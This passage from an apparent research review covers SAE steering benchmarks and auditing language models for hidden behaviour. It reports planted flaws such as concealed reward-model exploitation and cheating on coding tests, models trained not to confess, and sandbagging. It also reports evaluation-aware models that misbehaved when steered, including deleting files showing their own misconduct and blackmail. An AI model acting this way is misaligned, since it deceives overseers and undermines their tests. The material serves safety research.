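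*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the latents whose activity correlates most strongly with a behaviour are not the best set for steering. Latents with directions similar to a probe's tend to steer about equally well, which the paper connects to feature splitting, where several latents share one concept. The paper suggests adding such latents to the set.

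### Does a more interpretable dictionary steer better?

Researchers often choose an SAE by its automated interpretability score. Wang, Hu and colleagues (*Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, 2026) tested whether SAEs with higher scores are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs, covering five designs and six levels of sparsity on three language models, and compared each SAE's average interpretability score with its average steering score under the AxBench procedure.

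Kendall's rank correlation between the SAEs' interpretability and how well they steered was 0.298. If there are no ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active latents per token. It was −0.22 among those with about 520, though each of these groups had only 15 SAEs.

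Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next token. If p is the probability of the most likely token, their measure with the best-performing setting is

ΔC = −log p_after − (−log p_before)

If amplifying a latent lowers the top probability from 0.5 to 0.1, ΔC is 2.30 − 0.69 = 1.61. A large change in either direction marks a latent as a candidate for steering. The measure doesn't depend on which token becomes more or less likely, so it contains no information about the label.

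| Selection | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report a 52.52% improvement over the output score. That figure is the average difference, in percentage points, between the two methods' gains over unselected latents. The average improvement calculated from the scores in the table is about 30%. Some of that improvement may be luck, because the researchers tried several subsets of latents for each SAE and kept the one that steered best.

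These results support Arad and colleagues' main point under a single procedure, since selection by output score raised the average on all three models. All the averages are still well below AxBench's score for prompting.

After selection by confidence, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, not significantly different from zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability cannot predict which SAEs will steer well once the best latents are used. But the correlation compares whole SAEs, so an accurate label may still help predict what a particular latent will do.

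### Labels from forum posts

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the Neuronpedia labels with tags that people had given to their own posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to sports. They matched tags to latents in four steps:

1. Record which latents are active on each token of a post.
2. Treat a latent as predicting a tag if it is active on more than a certain share of the post's tokens, and try shares from 5% to 95%.
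3. Score each match by a version of F1 that adjusts for how common the tag is. For a tag on 1% of posts, each false positive counts about ten times as much as in the ordinary score.
4. Drop rare tags and latents with low output scores, then keep the 50 best matches.

They amplified these latents in layers 17 and 32 of Gemma 2 9B and scored the results with the AxBench ratings. On several forums, steering with the latents scored about as well as LoRA did in AxBench's published results. Prompting was still better.

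Better labels could explain this improvement, but so could tuning, because Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 strengths for each latent and chose among them by cross-validation. They write that AxBench used a single strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing a strength for each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 random latents with their Neuronpedia labels and got scores largely consistent with AxBench's, so tuning alone probably explains little of the improvement.

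The choice of latents did matter, because the selected latents steered better than random ones even when both had their original Neuronpedia labels. This was true even without the output score, which improved steering only modestly. A latent that closely matches a human tag seems more likely than average to promote that topic. The result for SAE-A was different, perhaps because a latent is less likely to match posts that people wrote and tagged by chance than to match 144 synthetic examples.

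The new concepts were also easier. "Dinosaur" and "alcohol" are easier to work into an answer than "Statements about the nature and condition of entities", and prompting also scored higher with the tags than with Neuronpedia labels. Easier concepts might have helped LoRA as well, but Jørgensen and Hansen compared their scores with LoRA's result on the original AxBench concepts, so matching that result does not show that SAEs would match LoRA on the new ones.

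The concept rating is the most convincing evidence for the new labels. With Neuronpedia labels, prompting got the concept into the text much more reliably than steering did. With tags, most of this gap closed, so the remaining difference in overall scores must come mainly from steered answers being less relevant or less fluent. Easier concepts alone would not explain why the gap in concept ratings narrowed.

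Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with publicly released SAEs. They found that very sparse and less sparse SAEs steered Gemma about equally well.

### Is prompting a fair rival?

Jørgensen and Hansen call the comparison with prompting somewhat unfair, because developers train chat models to follow instructions. Models get no comparable training for handling an extra vector in their residual stream. AxBench's prompts also tell the model to include the concept even if it seems out of place, which is almost exactly what the judge rewards.

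A user who wants text about baseball can just ask for it, so a steering method that needs a dictionary of 131,000 latents should offer something that prompting doesn't. It might be harder to circumvent than a prompt, or it might change a model's behaviour without adding text to its input, which matters in some safety tests of released models.

Prompting is a less suitable baseline for testing an explanation. If steering with a latent labeled "baseball" makes the model write about baseball in 60% of responses, and a prompt does so in 95%, the prompt's success isn't evidence against the label, because it only shows that the model can write about baseball.

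Other edits at the same layer are a better comparison for that purpose. Steering with random latents shows how often text about baseball appears after any strong edit. Steering with latents for other sports shows whether the effect is specific to baseball. Difference-in-means shows whether the layer has a direction that controls the topic at all, so if it works and the latent doesn't, the problem is probably the latent.

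The strengths also need to be comparable. Adding vectors of the same length in two different directions can have very different effects, so it is fairer to adjust each method until it changes the output by the same amount, or does the same amount of harm, and then compare how often the concept appears. Wu and colleagues did something close to this by plotting the concept rating against the instruction rating at every strength. ReFT-r1 had the highest concept rating at any given instruction rating, so its advantage did not depend on picking a favourable strength.

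*CLaS-Bench* (2026) compares vectors on a different task, making a model answer in a chosen language. Difference-in-means scored 84.5 and SAEs 42.3. This agrees with AxBench's ranking, but the benchmark used different layers for the two methods, which may explain some of the gap.

### Side effects and reliability

Average scores can hide how sensitive steering is to the strength of the edit. In AxBench, stronger edits lowered the instruction rating for every method. In earlier layers, the concept rating rose with strength at first and then fell. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model and think this makes it less useful in products than in research.

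A steered response can score well even if it includes something few users would want. In one of their examples, with an "alcohol" latent amplified, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly. This response scored 1.5 out of 2.

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined individual latents more closely by repeating the main demonstrations from "Scaling Monosemanticity" on Llama 3.1 8B, with public SAEs for all 32 layers. They reproduced the basic results. A coffee latent in layer 18 responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. Steering with it at a strength of 2 changed the favourite drink the model named from a margarita to coffee.

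Other latents worked only at particular strengths. One with a label about coffee and health produced text about coffee at a strength of 5, text about hot tea at 6 and broken grammar at 8. A tennis latent made the model name soccer as its favourite sport at 1 and tennis at 2. Latents for sadness and hypothetical statements needed strengths of 10 and 15. The researchers found that steering was often chaotic in early layers and had little effect in late ones.

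The examples show that a strength that works for one latent may not work for another. They do not show how often steering fails, because Ronge and colleagues chose the cases and did not estimate a failure rate. The switch from baseball to soccer is also weak evidence of a strange side effect, since the model's answer about its favourite sport was not stable to begin with and any small edit might have changed it. Steering a few random latents at the same strength would test this.

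An earlier Anthropic study found that steering strengths between −5 and 5 did little harm to a model's score on a general knowledge test. Ronge and colleagues also point out that this could simply mean the steering had little effect on anything. A test of side effects therefore needs to measure the intended effect on the same runs.

Vectors from labelled examples can be unreliable too. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) found that the effect of a single vector varied greatly from input to input. For some behaviours, steering pushed a large share of answers in the wrong direction. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun and colleagues, 2025) also found that vectors with a positive average effect often had the opposite effect on individual inputs. Steering worked better when the activation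 differences between paired training examples pointed in similar directions.

Suppose a vector raises the log-odds of the wanted answer by 2 on 70% of prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other 30%. The average effect is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1, which looks like a success. Someone relying on the vector to prevent harmful answers would still need to know that it has the opposite effect on 30% of prompts.

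### What successful steering shows about a latent's meaning

Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that successful steering can confirm the "ground truth" label of a latent, because it is a causal experiment and doesn't depend on one dataset of top examples. Steering is better evidence of a latent's effect than a list of texts that activate it. But it works by adding the decoder direction, often at a strength the model never produces, so it doesn't test when the encoder activates the latent. The "hair" latent in Arad and colleagues' earlier example steered well but had an input score of 0.

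Steering can show that a latent's label is wrong. Ronge and colleagues studied a latent labelled "references to coffee" that was also active on the word "coffin". When they strongly suppressed it, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with words like "casket" instead of "coffin". Both results suggest that the latent represents the letters "coff". A test that only amplified the latent and looked for mentions of coffee might have confirmed the wrong label.

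A failed steering test is harder to interpret than a successful one. Amplifying a latent labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics" did not make the model name a pigeon when asked for an example of a bird. At strengths of 2, 5 and 10, it named the American robin. The label could be wrong, or the latent could detect pigeons without making the model more likely to output the word.

Arad and colleagues found that some latents promote what usually follows a concept. One latent in Gemma 2 2B most favoured the token "contact" and was active on such words. Amplifying it made the model repeatedly write about "lenses", as if the previous word had been "contact". A judge looking for "contact" would probably have called this a failure, even though the effect fits what the latent responds to.

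The label can also be too narrow. Jørgensen and Hansen matched one latent with "cavalry". When they amplified it, the model rewrote "The chicken is ready to eat" as a sentence about a horse. The judge scored the output 0 for the concept, which they list as a possible AxBench mistake. But the latent might represent horses in general, in which case the score was correct.

AxBench cannot settle this, because its judge checks for one proposed concept without comparing it with alternatives. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output test comes closer, since its judge has to match a description to one of three sets of steered texts. To decide between "cavalry" and "horses", a researcher could amplify the latent on prompts about farming, racing and modern warfare. If the latent represents cavalry, soldiers should keep appearing, but if it represents horses, the farming and racing stories should have horses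 without soldiers.

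## Finding hidden behaviour with and without access to internals

A steering benchmark starts with a concept someone has already named. Checking a model before its release is harder, because the checker doesn't know what, if anything, is wrong with it, and asking the model may not reveal a flaw. Access to internals ought to be especially useful here.

To test whether access to internals helps uncover hidden behaviour, researchers train a model to have a particular flaw and conceal it. Investigators who don't know the flaw then try to find it. Some can examine the model's internals, and those who can only talk to it serve as the baseline. Because the researchers planted the flaw, they can check the investigators' answers.

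### Anthropic's auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game of this kind. One group of researchers invented 52 errors that reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training, might make. For example, reward models supposedly gave high scores to recipes containing chocolate, even omelette recipes. The group taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that these errors were real and trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited errors it had not been trained to exploit, so it seemed to have learned a general aim of pleasing reward models. The group also trained it never to admit this aim.

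Four teams then investigated the model, with different levels of access to it and to its training data. The investigation was open-ended at first. The organisers then told the teams about one of the 52 behaviours and asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason. Every team answered correctly except the one without the training data.

The best team needed 90 minutes of one researcher's time. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked through the active SAE latents. One latent was most active on training documents about reward-model errors. Anthropic's researchers then ran the same sentence through a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query. The search found the documents just as well without using the model's activations. Before running it, the researchers thought they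 had extracted knowledge the model was hiding.

SAEs did better when the search started from a symptom. Searching the training data for text similar to a chocolate omelette recipe finds only more recipes. The latents active while the model wrote the recipe included some for reward-model errors, and switching these on and off showed that they caused the model to add chocolate. This is good evidence that SAEs can connect a behaviour to its cause when a text search fails, though someone has to notice the behaviour first.

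The game can't show how much access to internals helps. There were only four teams, and they differed in their access to both the model and the data, so the fourth team's failure could have several causes. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance. It also points out that a real model may have no small set of training documents that explains what is wrong with it.

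### AuditBench

Human teams are scarce, and nobody can repeat an investigation after learning the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI investigator, which can start each investigation with no memory of the last. The study planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Some, such as flattery, appear in most conversations. Others need a trigger. For example, one behaviour is to give only positive feedback when users say they work at Anthropic.

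They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training some models on conversations that showed it and others on 40,000 documents that described a fictional model with it. They also trained the models against confessing in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates conversations with the confessions edited out. In Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), it also learns from the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of suppressing confession make 56 models.

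Without training against confession, the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations confessed on about 9%. Training against confession with KTO reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%, as Sheshadri and colleagues report in a post on the benchmark.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target and set its instructions. In 12 of the 13 configurations, it also had one of these tools:

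- Prefilling: the investigator writes the first words of the target's reply.
- User sampling: the target writes the user's next message instead of a reply.
- Text completion: the target continues a piece of text outside the chat format.
- Scaffolded versions of these three: another model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, and the investigator gets all the results at once.
- Petri: the investigator reads summaries and transcripts from a separate automated audit.
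- Internal tools: SAE latents, activation oracles (which describe activations in words), the logit lens (which applies the output matrix to a middle layer), and two steering vectors, one for honesty and one for confession.

After writing 25,000 tokens, the investigator made ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess described the planted behaviour. There were 16 runs for each target and configuration, and the average success rates over all 56 targets included:

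| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the internal tools matched the scaffolded ones. How much they helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

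| Behaviour planted with | Training against confession | Average effect of the five internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | +6.7 percentage points |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 |
| Conversations | SFT | Within 1 point of chat alone |
| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 |

The gain in the first row understates how much the better internal tools helped, because it includes steering towards honesty, which lowered success on those targets by 11 points. The other four tools averaged about 51% success, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. Activation oracles and the confession vector helped most, while SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of target. But scaffolded text completion succeeded 86.6% of the time on the first-row targets.

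Scaffolded text completion also worked much better on the two groups of targets trained on documents, where it scored 86.6% and 82.6%. Its overall average of 58.0% implies a score of only about 31% on those trained on conversations. A model trained on documents about its own flaw may write more such documents when given raw text to continue. On the hardest targets, which were trained on conversations and with KTO, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points.

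The tools differed in their prompts as well as in their access to internals. The SAE, logit-lens and oracle tools showed the investigator results from 50 fixed, generic prompts, while the scaffolded tools produced new prompts and accepted hints about what to look for. A behaviour that needs an Anthropic employee in the conversation may leave no trace in the activations on 50 generic questions. None of the internal tools helped to find that behaviour. Scaffolded user sampling found it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the SFT targets, because the target wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. A fairer test of SAEs would run them on the same varied prompts.

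### Why accurate tools did not always help

SAEs did help with one target, a model that criticised proposals to regulate AI. With chat alone, the investigator found the behaviour in one of 16 runs. When it could also read SAE latents for AI governance and regulation, it asked about AI policy and succeeded in eight. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two of the scaffolded tools. However, this target was one of 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had used to tune their tools, so it is a favourable case.

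More often, a tool produced relevant information and the investigator failed to use it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. They measured each tool by giving its outputs to a classifier that knew the planted behaviour and asking whether each output was strong evidence for it. They reported the share of targets for which at least 10% of the outputs qualified, so a tool can pass this test even if 90% of its outputs are useless. The classifier's task is also easier than the investigator's, because it only has to recognise evidence for a known answer.

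One target cheated on programming problems it couldn't solve by writing code that returned the expected test results. The SAE tool listed latents for competitive programming, a good lead, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Another target became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this behaviour, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy.

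The investigator never tried unscaffolded text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could prefill the target's response, it often supplied words the target would probably have used anyway. The scaffolded tools succeeded partly because they made these choices for the investigator.

Other tools distracted the investigator. With the honesty vector, targets often admitted to faults they did not have, which gave the investigator false leads. With Petri, the investigator found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but it found a behaviour about animal welfare in 37, down from 60. It asked the target about a third as many questions as with chat alone, and in half of the runs that used Petri's summaries, it used those questions to follow up ideas from Petri.

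So the success rates depend on both the tool and the investigator using it. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve, and much stronger models than Claude Haiku 4.5 are now available. A low score for SAEs here is good evidence that giving a small model a list of latents does not help it much, but weaker evidence that the latents contained nothing useful.

### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

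Training a model on one narrow behaviour may leave unusually clear traces. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a study by Minder and colleagues in which an AI agent that compared activations before and after such training identified the subject of the training much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. A flaw that developed gradually during ordinary training might be more diffuse. If so, AuditBench would make internal tools look better than they are.

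The bias could also favour tools that don't use internals. A model that has read 40,000 documents about its flaw can repeat their description of it, but a model with a natural flaw may not have read any such description. The two planting methods gave different results, which shows that this matters. The type of flaw matters too. In another game that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, prompting alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

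Planted flaws can also show whether steering reveals what a model would do outside a test. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to add type hints (notes on what kind of data each variable holds) to Python code during tests but not in normal use. Adding a steering vector made the model behave during a test as it did in normal use. Because the researchers had chosen both behaviours, they could tell the vector had worked.

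*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports a similar experiment with prompting as a baseline. Its model had learned to produce a marker when it judged it was being tested. Telling the model it was not being tested reduced the marker to almost zero on every dataset, and vectors were less effective. Prompting may be a weaker baseline for a model that has reason to distrust such a statement, since an evaluator could say the same thing even during a test.

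### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 during safety tests

With a released model, nobody knows in advance whether there is a flaw to find. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often wrote during safety tests that it seemed to be in a test, so its good behaviour might depend on evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises when it is being tested. Anthropic examined this problem in the system card (2025), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests.

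Anthropic's researchers chose 14 vectors that might represent the idea that a scenario isn't real. Ten were the directions of SAE latents with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". Four came from pairs of prompts, such as one describing a real scenario and one describing a fictional one. The researchers steered against each vector at every token and checked whether the model behaved worse.

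The main test used 100 honeypot prompts, which give a model a chance to do something wrong and apparently get away with it. Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested more than 80% of the time and never took the bad action. Steering against any of the vectors made it mention tests less often. With some vectors, it also took bad actions, up to 8–9% of the time. In one case, it deleted files that showed its own misconduct. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, took bad actions on about 11% of the same prompts without steering.

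As a control, the researchers steered against ten random SAE latents, using vectors of the same length as those for the chosen latents. The model's mentions of tests fell by less than with the chosen latents, and it took no bad actions. This is good evidence that an edit of that size isn't enough by itself to make the model misbehave.

Ten controls are too few to establish much about a single vector. Under the formula Méloux and colleagues recommend, a chosen vector that beats all ten has p = 1/11 ≈ 0.09, even before correcting for having picked the best vector among many. Bad actions under several vectors are stronger evidence. If, for example, five of the ten chosen latents produced bad actions and none of the ten random ones did, that split would occur by chance only 1.6% of the time. But several of the chosen latents have similar labels about fiction and fantasy, so they are not independent.

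The random latents also aren't a matched control for the four prompt-pair vectors, because Anthropic did not scale those vectors to a standard length. It chose the steering strengths by trial and error, aiming for the largest visible effects without badly degrading the text.

The results varied between tests. On 50 prompts that tempted the model to sabotage research, the rate of bad actions rose from zero to a few percent, but it stayed at zero on a test about financial crimes. In longer conversations with an automated auditor, the strongest vectors increased concerning behaviour clearly more than random latents did. Most of this behaviour was compliance with harmful instructions, with no sign that the model was pursuing harmful goals of its own.

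Anthropic also used 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model to check whether four of the latents predicted behaviour without any steering. Among responses that did not mention a test, the latents distinguished good behaviour from bad slightly better than chance. This is weak evidence that the unedited model uses what the latents represent, and they explain little of the variation in behaviour.

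### Which control should the vector beat?

The type of control can matter as much as the number of controls. The UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's method on GLM-5, an open model, in a scenario where the model could blackmail someone. According to an AI-written news summary, Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, the team made control vectors from pairs of sentences unrelated to testing. One pair differed only in whether someone put a book on the top or bottom shelf. The vector made from that pair changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector designed to suppress evaluation awareness.

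Steering towards "top shelf" made the model say more often that it was in a test and stopped the blackmail, while steering towards "bottom shelf" usually led to blackmail. This is a serious problem for using unrelated vectors as neutral controls. But the same pattern would occur if the shelf vector happened to overlap with the model's representation of tests. The institute's team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal a real effect of evaluation awareness.

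Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, measured this kind of overlap. They studied a difference-in-means vector intended to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic. To make the comparison fair, they scaled each vector until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount. The real vector had an effect of 4.23, and they compared it with three kinds of control:

| Control vectors | 95th percentile of effects | Controls that beat the real vector | Cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with it |
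|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Random directions among the eight along which activations vary most | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 7.8% |
| Same training pairs, with "positive" and "negative" swapped at random | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25.3% |

Random directions are an easy control to beat because nearly all of them are almost at right angles to the real vector. Swapped-pair vectors are much harder to beat, partly because they often recreate the real vector. All four that beat the real vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.80 with it. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend reporting these similarities along with the p-value. For the shelf vector, this would help show whether an unrelated direction had changed the blackmail rate or the control was partly an evaluation-awareness vector.

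### One vector, two effects

Even if a vector represents evaluation awareness, it may also affect good behaviour directly. Anthropic thought this unlikely for Claude Sonnet 4.5, because neither the prompt pairs nor the latents' labels mention ethics, but could not rule it out.

In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) studied QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. They identified the 5,000 neurons whose activity differed most between sentences stating that the model was being tested and the rest of its reasoning. Fixing these neurons at their average values from the other sentences almost eliminated such statements, while doing the same to random neurons from the same layers had little effect.

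The model also refused fewer harmful requests, even in responses where it had not mentioned a test. The loss of statements about tests explained only 4% to 10% of the drop in refusals. To test for a direct effect, Feng and colleagues took the change their edit made to a layer's output and removed the part along a known refusal direction, using the same projection as amnesic probing. Statements about tests stayed rare, but about half of the lost refusals returned. Much of the original effect therefore came from suppressing refusal directly. Refusing harmful requests is not the same as declining to delete incriminating files, and QwQ is a different model. But the result shows that an edit can directly affect behaviour even when the labels have no ethical content.

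Other experiments suggest that these vectors are less specific than their labels. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering an open OpenAI model with latents for sycophancy increased evaluation awareness about as much as steering with latents for scheming. Steering might itself increase evaluation awareness if the model can detect the edit. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven open models to report when they were being steered, and the best detected 95.5% of concepts it had not been trained on. These models were trained specifically to detect steering, so the result does not show that Claude detected Anthropic's edits.

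### Chosen and random latents in a test of underperformance

Researchers have also used steering to look for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reports that latents related to testing could partly restore the hidden abilities of Llama 3.3 70B. A small related study compared such latents with unrelated ones. Llama answered 58.6% of 1,000 questions about dangerous subjects correctly when told to do its best, but 15.6% when told to underperform. The researchers then steered it with 15 latents at four strengths each and calculated

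recovery = (steered accuracy − 15.6%) / (58.6% − 15.6%)

Some latents related to testing or sandbagging recovered more ability than unrelated ones, and about as much as latents for expertise and truthfulness. But a latent for Japanese emoticons also helped, and nobody could explain why. Adding a sentence to the prompt saying the model was in real use, not a test, also worked.

Guessing also accounts for some apparent recovery. The questions have four options, so random answers would be right 25% of the time, which gives a recovery of (25 − 15.6)/43 ≈ 0.22. An edit could score 0.22 by disrupting the instruction to underperform, without restoring any knowledge. The study is weak evidence that the chosen latents represent sandbagging. The underperformance also came from a simple instruction that a prompt could easily override.

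### Newer system cards and single-model evidence

Anthropic has continued to steer against evaluation awareness in newer models. It concluded that doing so in Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) modestly increased cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions but had limited effects elsewhere, as quoted by the blogger Zvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a passage reporting that random controls had substantially smaller effects than the strongest vector.

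Anthropic suggests that the model may recognise misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, in which case it would do the same in normal use. Zvi comments that this should not be hard to check. One way would be to steer against evaluation awareness on real requests for harmful help. If refusals fell there too, the steering vector would be suppressing something the model uses outside tests.

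*Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which was released in April 2026, describes much the same pattern. Steering made the model more cooperative with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Anthropic later reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions for its users, and that internal analysis indicated it was aware of breaking the rules as it did so. A latent for wrongdoing could be active just because the text describes wrongdoing, so the claim about awareness needs a comparison with harmless actions described in similar words.

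Outsiders cannot repeat these experiments on Claude because Anthropic does not release its weights. Experiments on GLM-5 or QwQ test the method and can reveal ways it produces misleading results, but they cannot show whether its results on Claude were misleading. Similar results across several Claude models make a fluke less likely, though one company's models and methods may share the same weaknesses.

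The result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 still supports the narrow claim that, on these prompts, steering against some chosen vectors made the model misbehave more than steering against ten random latents did. That is enough to doubt that its perfect score on the honeypots would hold under all conditions. But the 8–9% rate does not estimate how often the model would misbehave in normal use, because it came from the most effective vector, at a strength chosen to produce a large effect.

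## Proposed standards for accepting a claim

Even a controlled steering experiment can support a weaker claim than the vector's label implies, because a vector meant to suppress evaluation awareness may also suppress refusals directly. Several groups have proposed general rules for how much evidence a claim needs, and they largely agree that the evidence should match the kind of claim. Researchers disagree more about whether an explanation counts as progress if nobody can use it.

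### Grades of evidence

Lamsiyah and colleagues set out three grades of evidence for each of the four kinds of claim about a latent:

| Claim | Weak | Moderate | Stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | A label based only on selected top examples | The label predicts activity on new positive and negative examples | The label survives hard negatives and counterexamples, and distinguishes the latent from similar ones |
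| Prediction | A correlation in the training data | Performance on new data, compared with a relevant baseline | Matched labels for the baseline, tests of generalisation and calibration, and checks for confounding or leaked data |
| Mechanism | The latent is active alongside the behaviour, or an edit without adequate controls changes it | A targeted edit has the predicted effect | Changes to the input's meaning, controls for reconstruction error, and tests of other pathways |
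| Control | A few chosen successes | Improvement over a baseline, with effects on other abilities measured | Matched selection and baselines, with tests of robustness, side effects and persistence |

Suppose a language model labels film reviews as positive or negative, and a researcher claims that one latent is "the model's sentiment feature". The twenty texts that activate the latent most are all glowing reviews, which is weak evidence for the description. The evidence becomes moderate if the label "positive sentiment" predicts which new reviews activate the latent. The researcher could get stronger evidence by testing the latent on "I expected a wonderful film and got this", which contains praise but isn't positive, and by checking that the label doesn't fit a neighbouring latent for enthusiasm equally well.

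Suppose the latent sorts 88% of new reviews correctly and a linear probe trained on the same labels sorts 95%. The evidence that the latent predicts sentiment is still moderate, because that grade requires a comparison with a baseline but does not require the latent to outperform it. However, the probe's higher accuracy removes the main reason to use the latent for sorting reviews.

If setting the latent to zero changes the model's answer from "positive" to "negative", the evidence for a mechanism is also moderate. A direction can easily earn this grade for the wrong reason, as the one that worked through a dormant pathway in GPT-2's MLP would have. Stronger evidence would come from changing "wonderful" to "dreadful" in the review, checking that the latent and the answer change together, and looking for other routes from the review to the answer.

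A few cheerful completions would be weak evidence for a claim of control, and success with one prompt template would add little. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a study of sentiment circuits in Gemma 2 2B in which F1 on film reviews rose 37.2 points with one template and 3.0 with another.

The grades apply to a claim in a particular setting, not to a whole paper, so the same latent could have weak evidence for mechanism and stronger evidence for control. They don't specify how many hard negatives are enough or how large an effect should be, so whoever applies them has to judge both.

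### The causal ladder

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims using a scale that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed for causal questions in general. Its three rungs, applied to the sentiment latent, are:

- Association: the latent tends to be active when the model answers "positive".
- Intervention: setting the latent to zero makes the model answer "positive" less often across a set of reviews.
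- Counterfactual: the model called this particular review positive, but would have called it negative if the latent had been inactive.

Evidence on one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. The latent and the answer could be associated because both depend on an earlier layer. An average effect can hide opposite effects on individual reviews, as it can with steering vectors.

A researcher can run a network on the same review with and without a particular edit and measure the effect directly, whereas a doctor cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same moment. It is less clear which edit answers the counterfactual question, because "inactive" could mean zero, an average value or the value on a negative review, and later components may compensate for the change. Joshi and colleagues say that a counterfactual claim needs a model of what stays fixed, and they consider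 it an open question when activation patching gives the counterfactual answer.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers to see how well the wording matched the evidence. They assigned one rung to each claim's method and another to its language, and found that about half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence. For example, a paper might say that a layer "encodes" sentiment when the researchers had only trained a probe. But many researchers use "encodes" to mean just that a probe can extract the information. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge this and call the mismatches potential, so the study measures how often wording is ambiguous, not how often claims are false.

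Evidence on the right rung can still fit several explanations, as the theorems on non-uniqueness show. Joshi and colleagues call a quantity identifiable if the evidence and assumptions determine it, apart from differences that don't matter, such as the order or scale of the latents. Their example is an autoencoder trained on pairs of texts that differ in a few concepts. The method can provably recover sentiment if sentiment sometimes changes without the topic, but if the topic changes whenever sentiment does, it cannot separate the two, however low its training loss.

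How much separation a researcher needs depends on the task. Classifying texts only requires that a linear classifier can still separate the classes. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may only require finding the group of directions that contains the concept, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires finding its individual elements.

### An audit of ten papers

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want interpretability researchers to state their identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for a causal conclusion to follow from a result. Economists who claim a causal effect usually do this. Activation patching, for instance, relies on the assumption that the patch does not open a dormant pathway.

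They audited ten well-known papers, including the ones that introduced the IOI circuit and ACDC, "Towards Monosemanticity" and "Scaling Monosemanticity", using four questions:

| Question | Results |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim and give the basis for it? | 0 explicit claims with a basis, 2 explicit claims without one, 8 implicit claims |
| Does the main text state the assumptions? | 0 in a dedicated section, 6 partly, 4 not at all |
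| Does the paper test whether the claim could be false? | 0 yes, 3 with a sensitivity analysis only, 7 no |
| Does it use a score such as faithfulness as causal support without separately stating the assumptions? | 5 yes, 3 partly, 2 no |

The two papers that separated scores from assumptions were both mainly about how such scores can fail. One was Makelov and colleagues' study of misleading directions.

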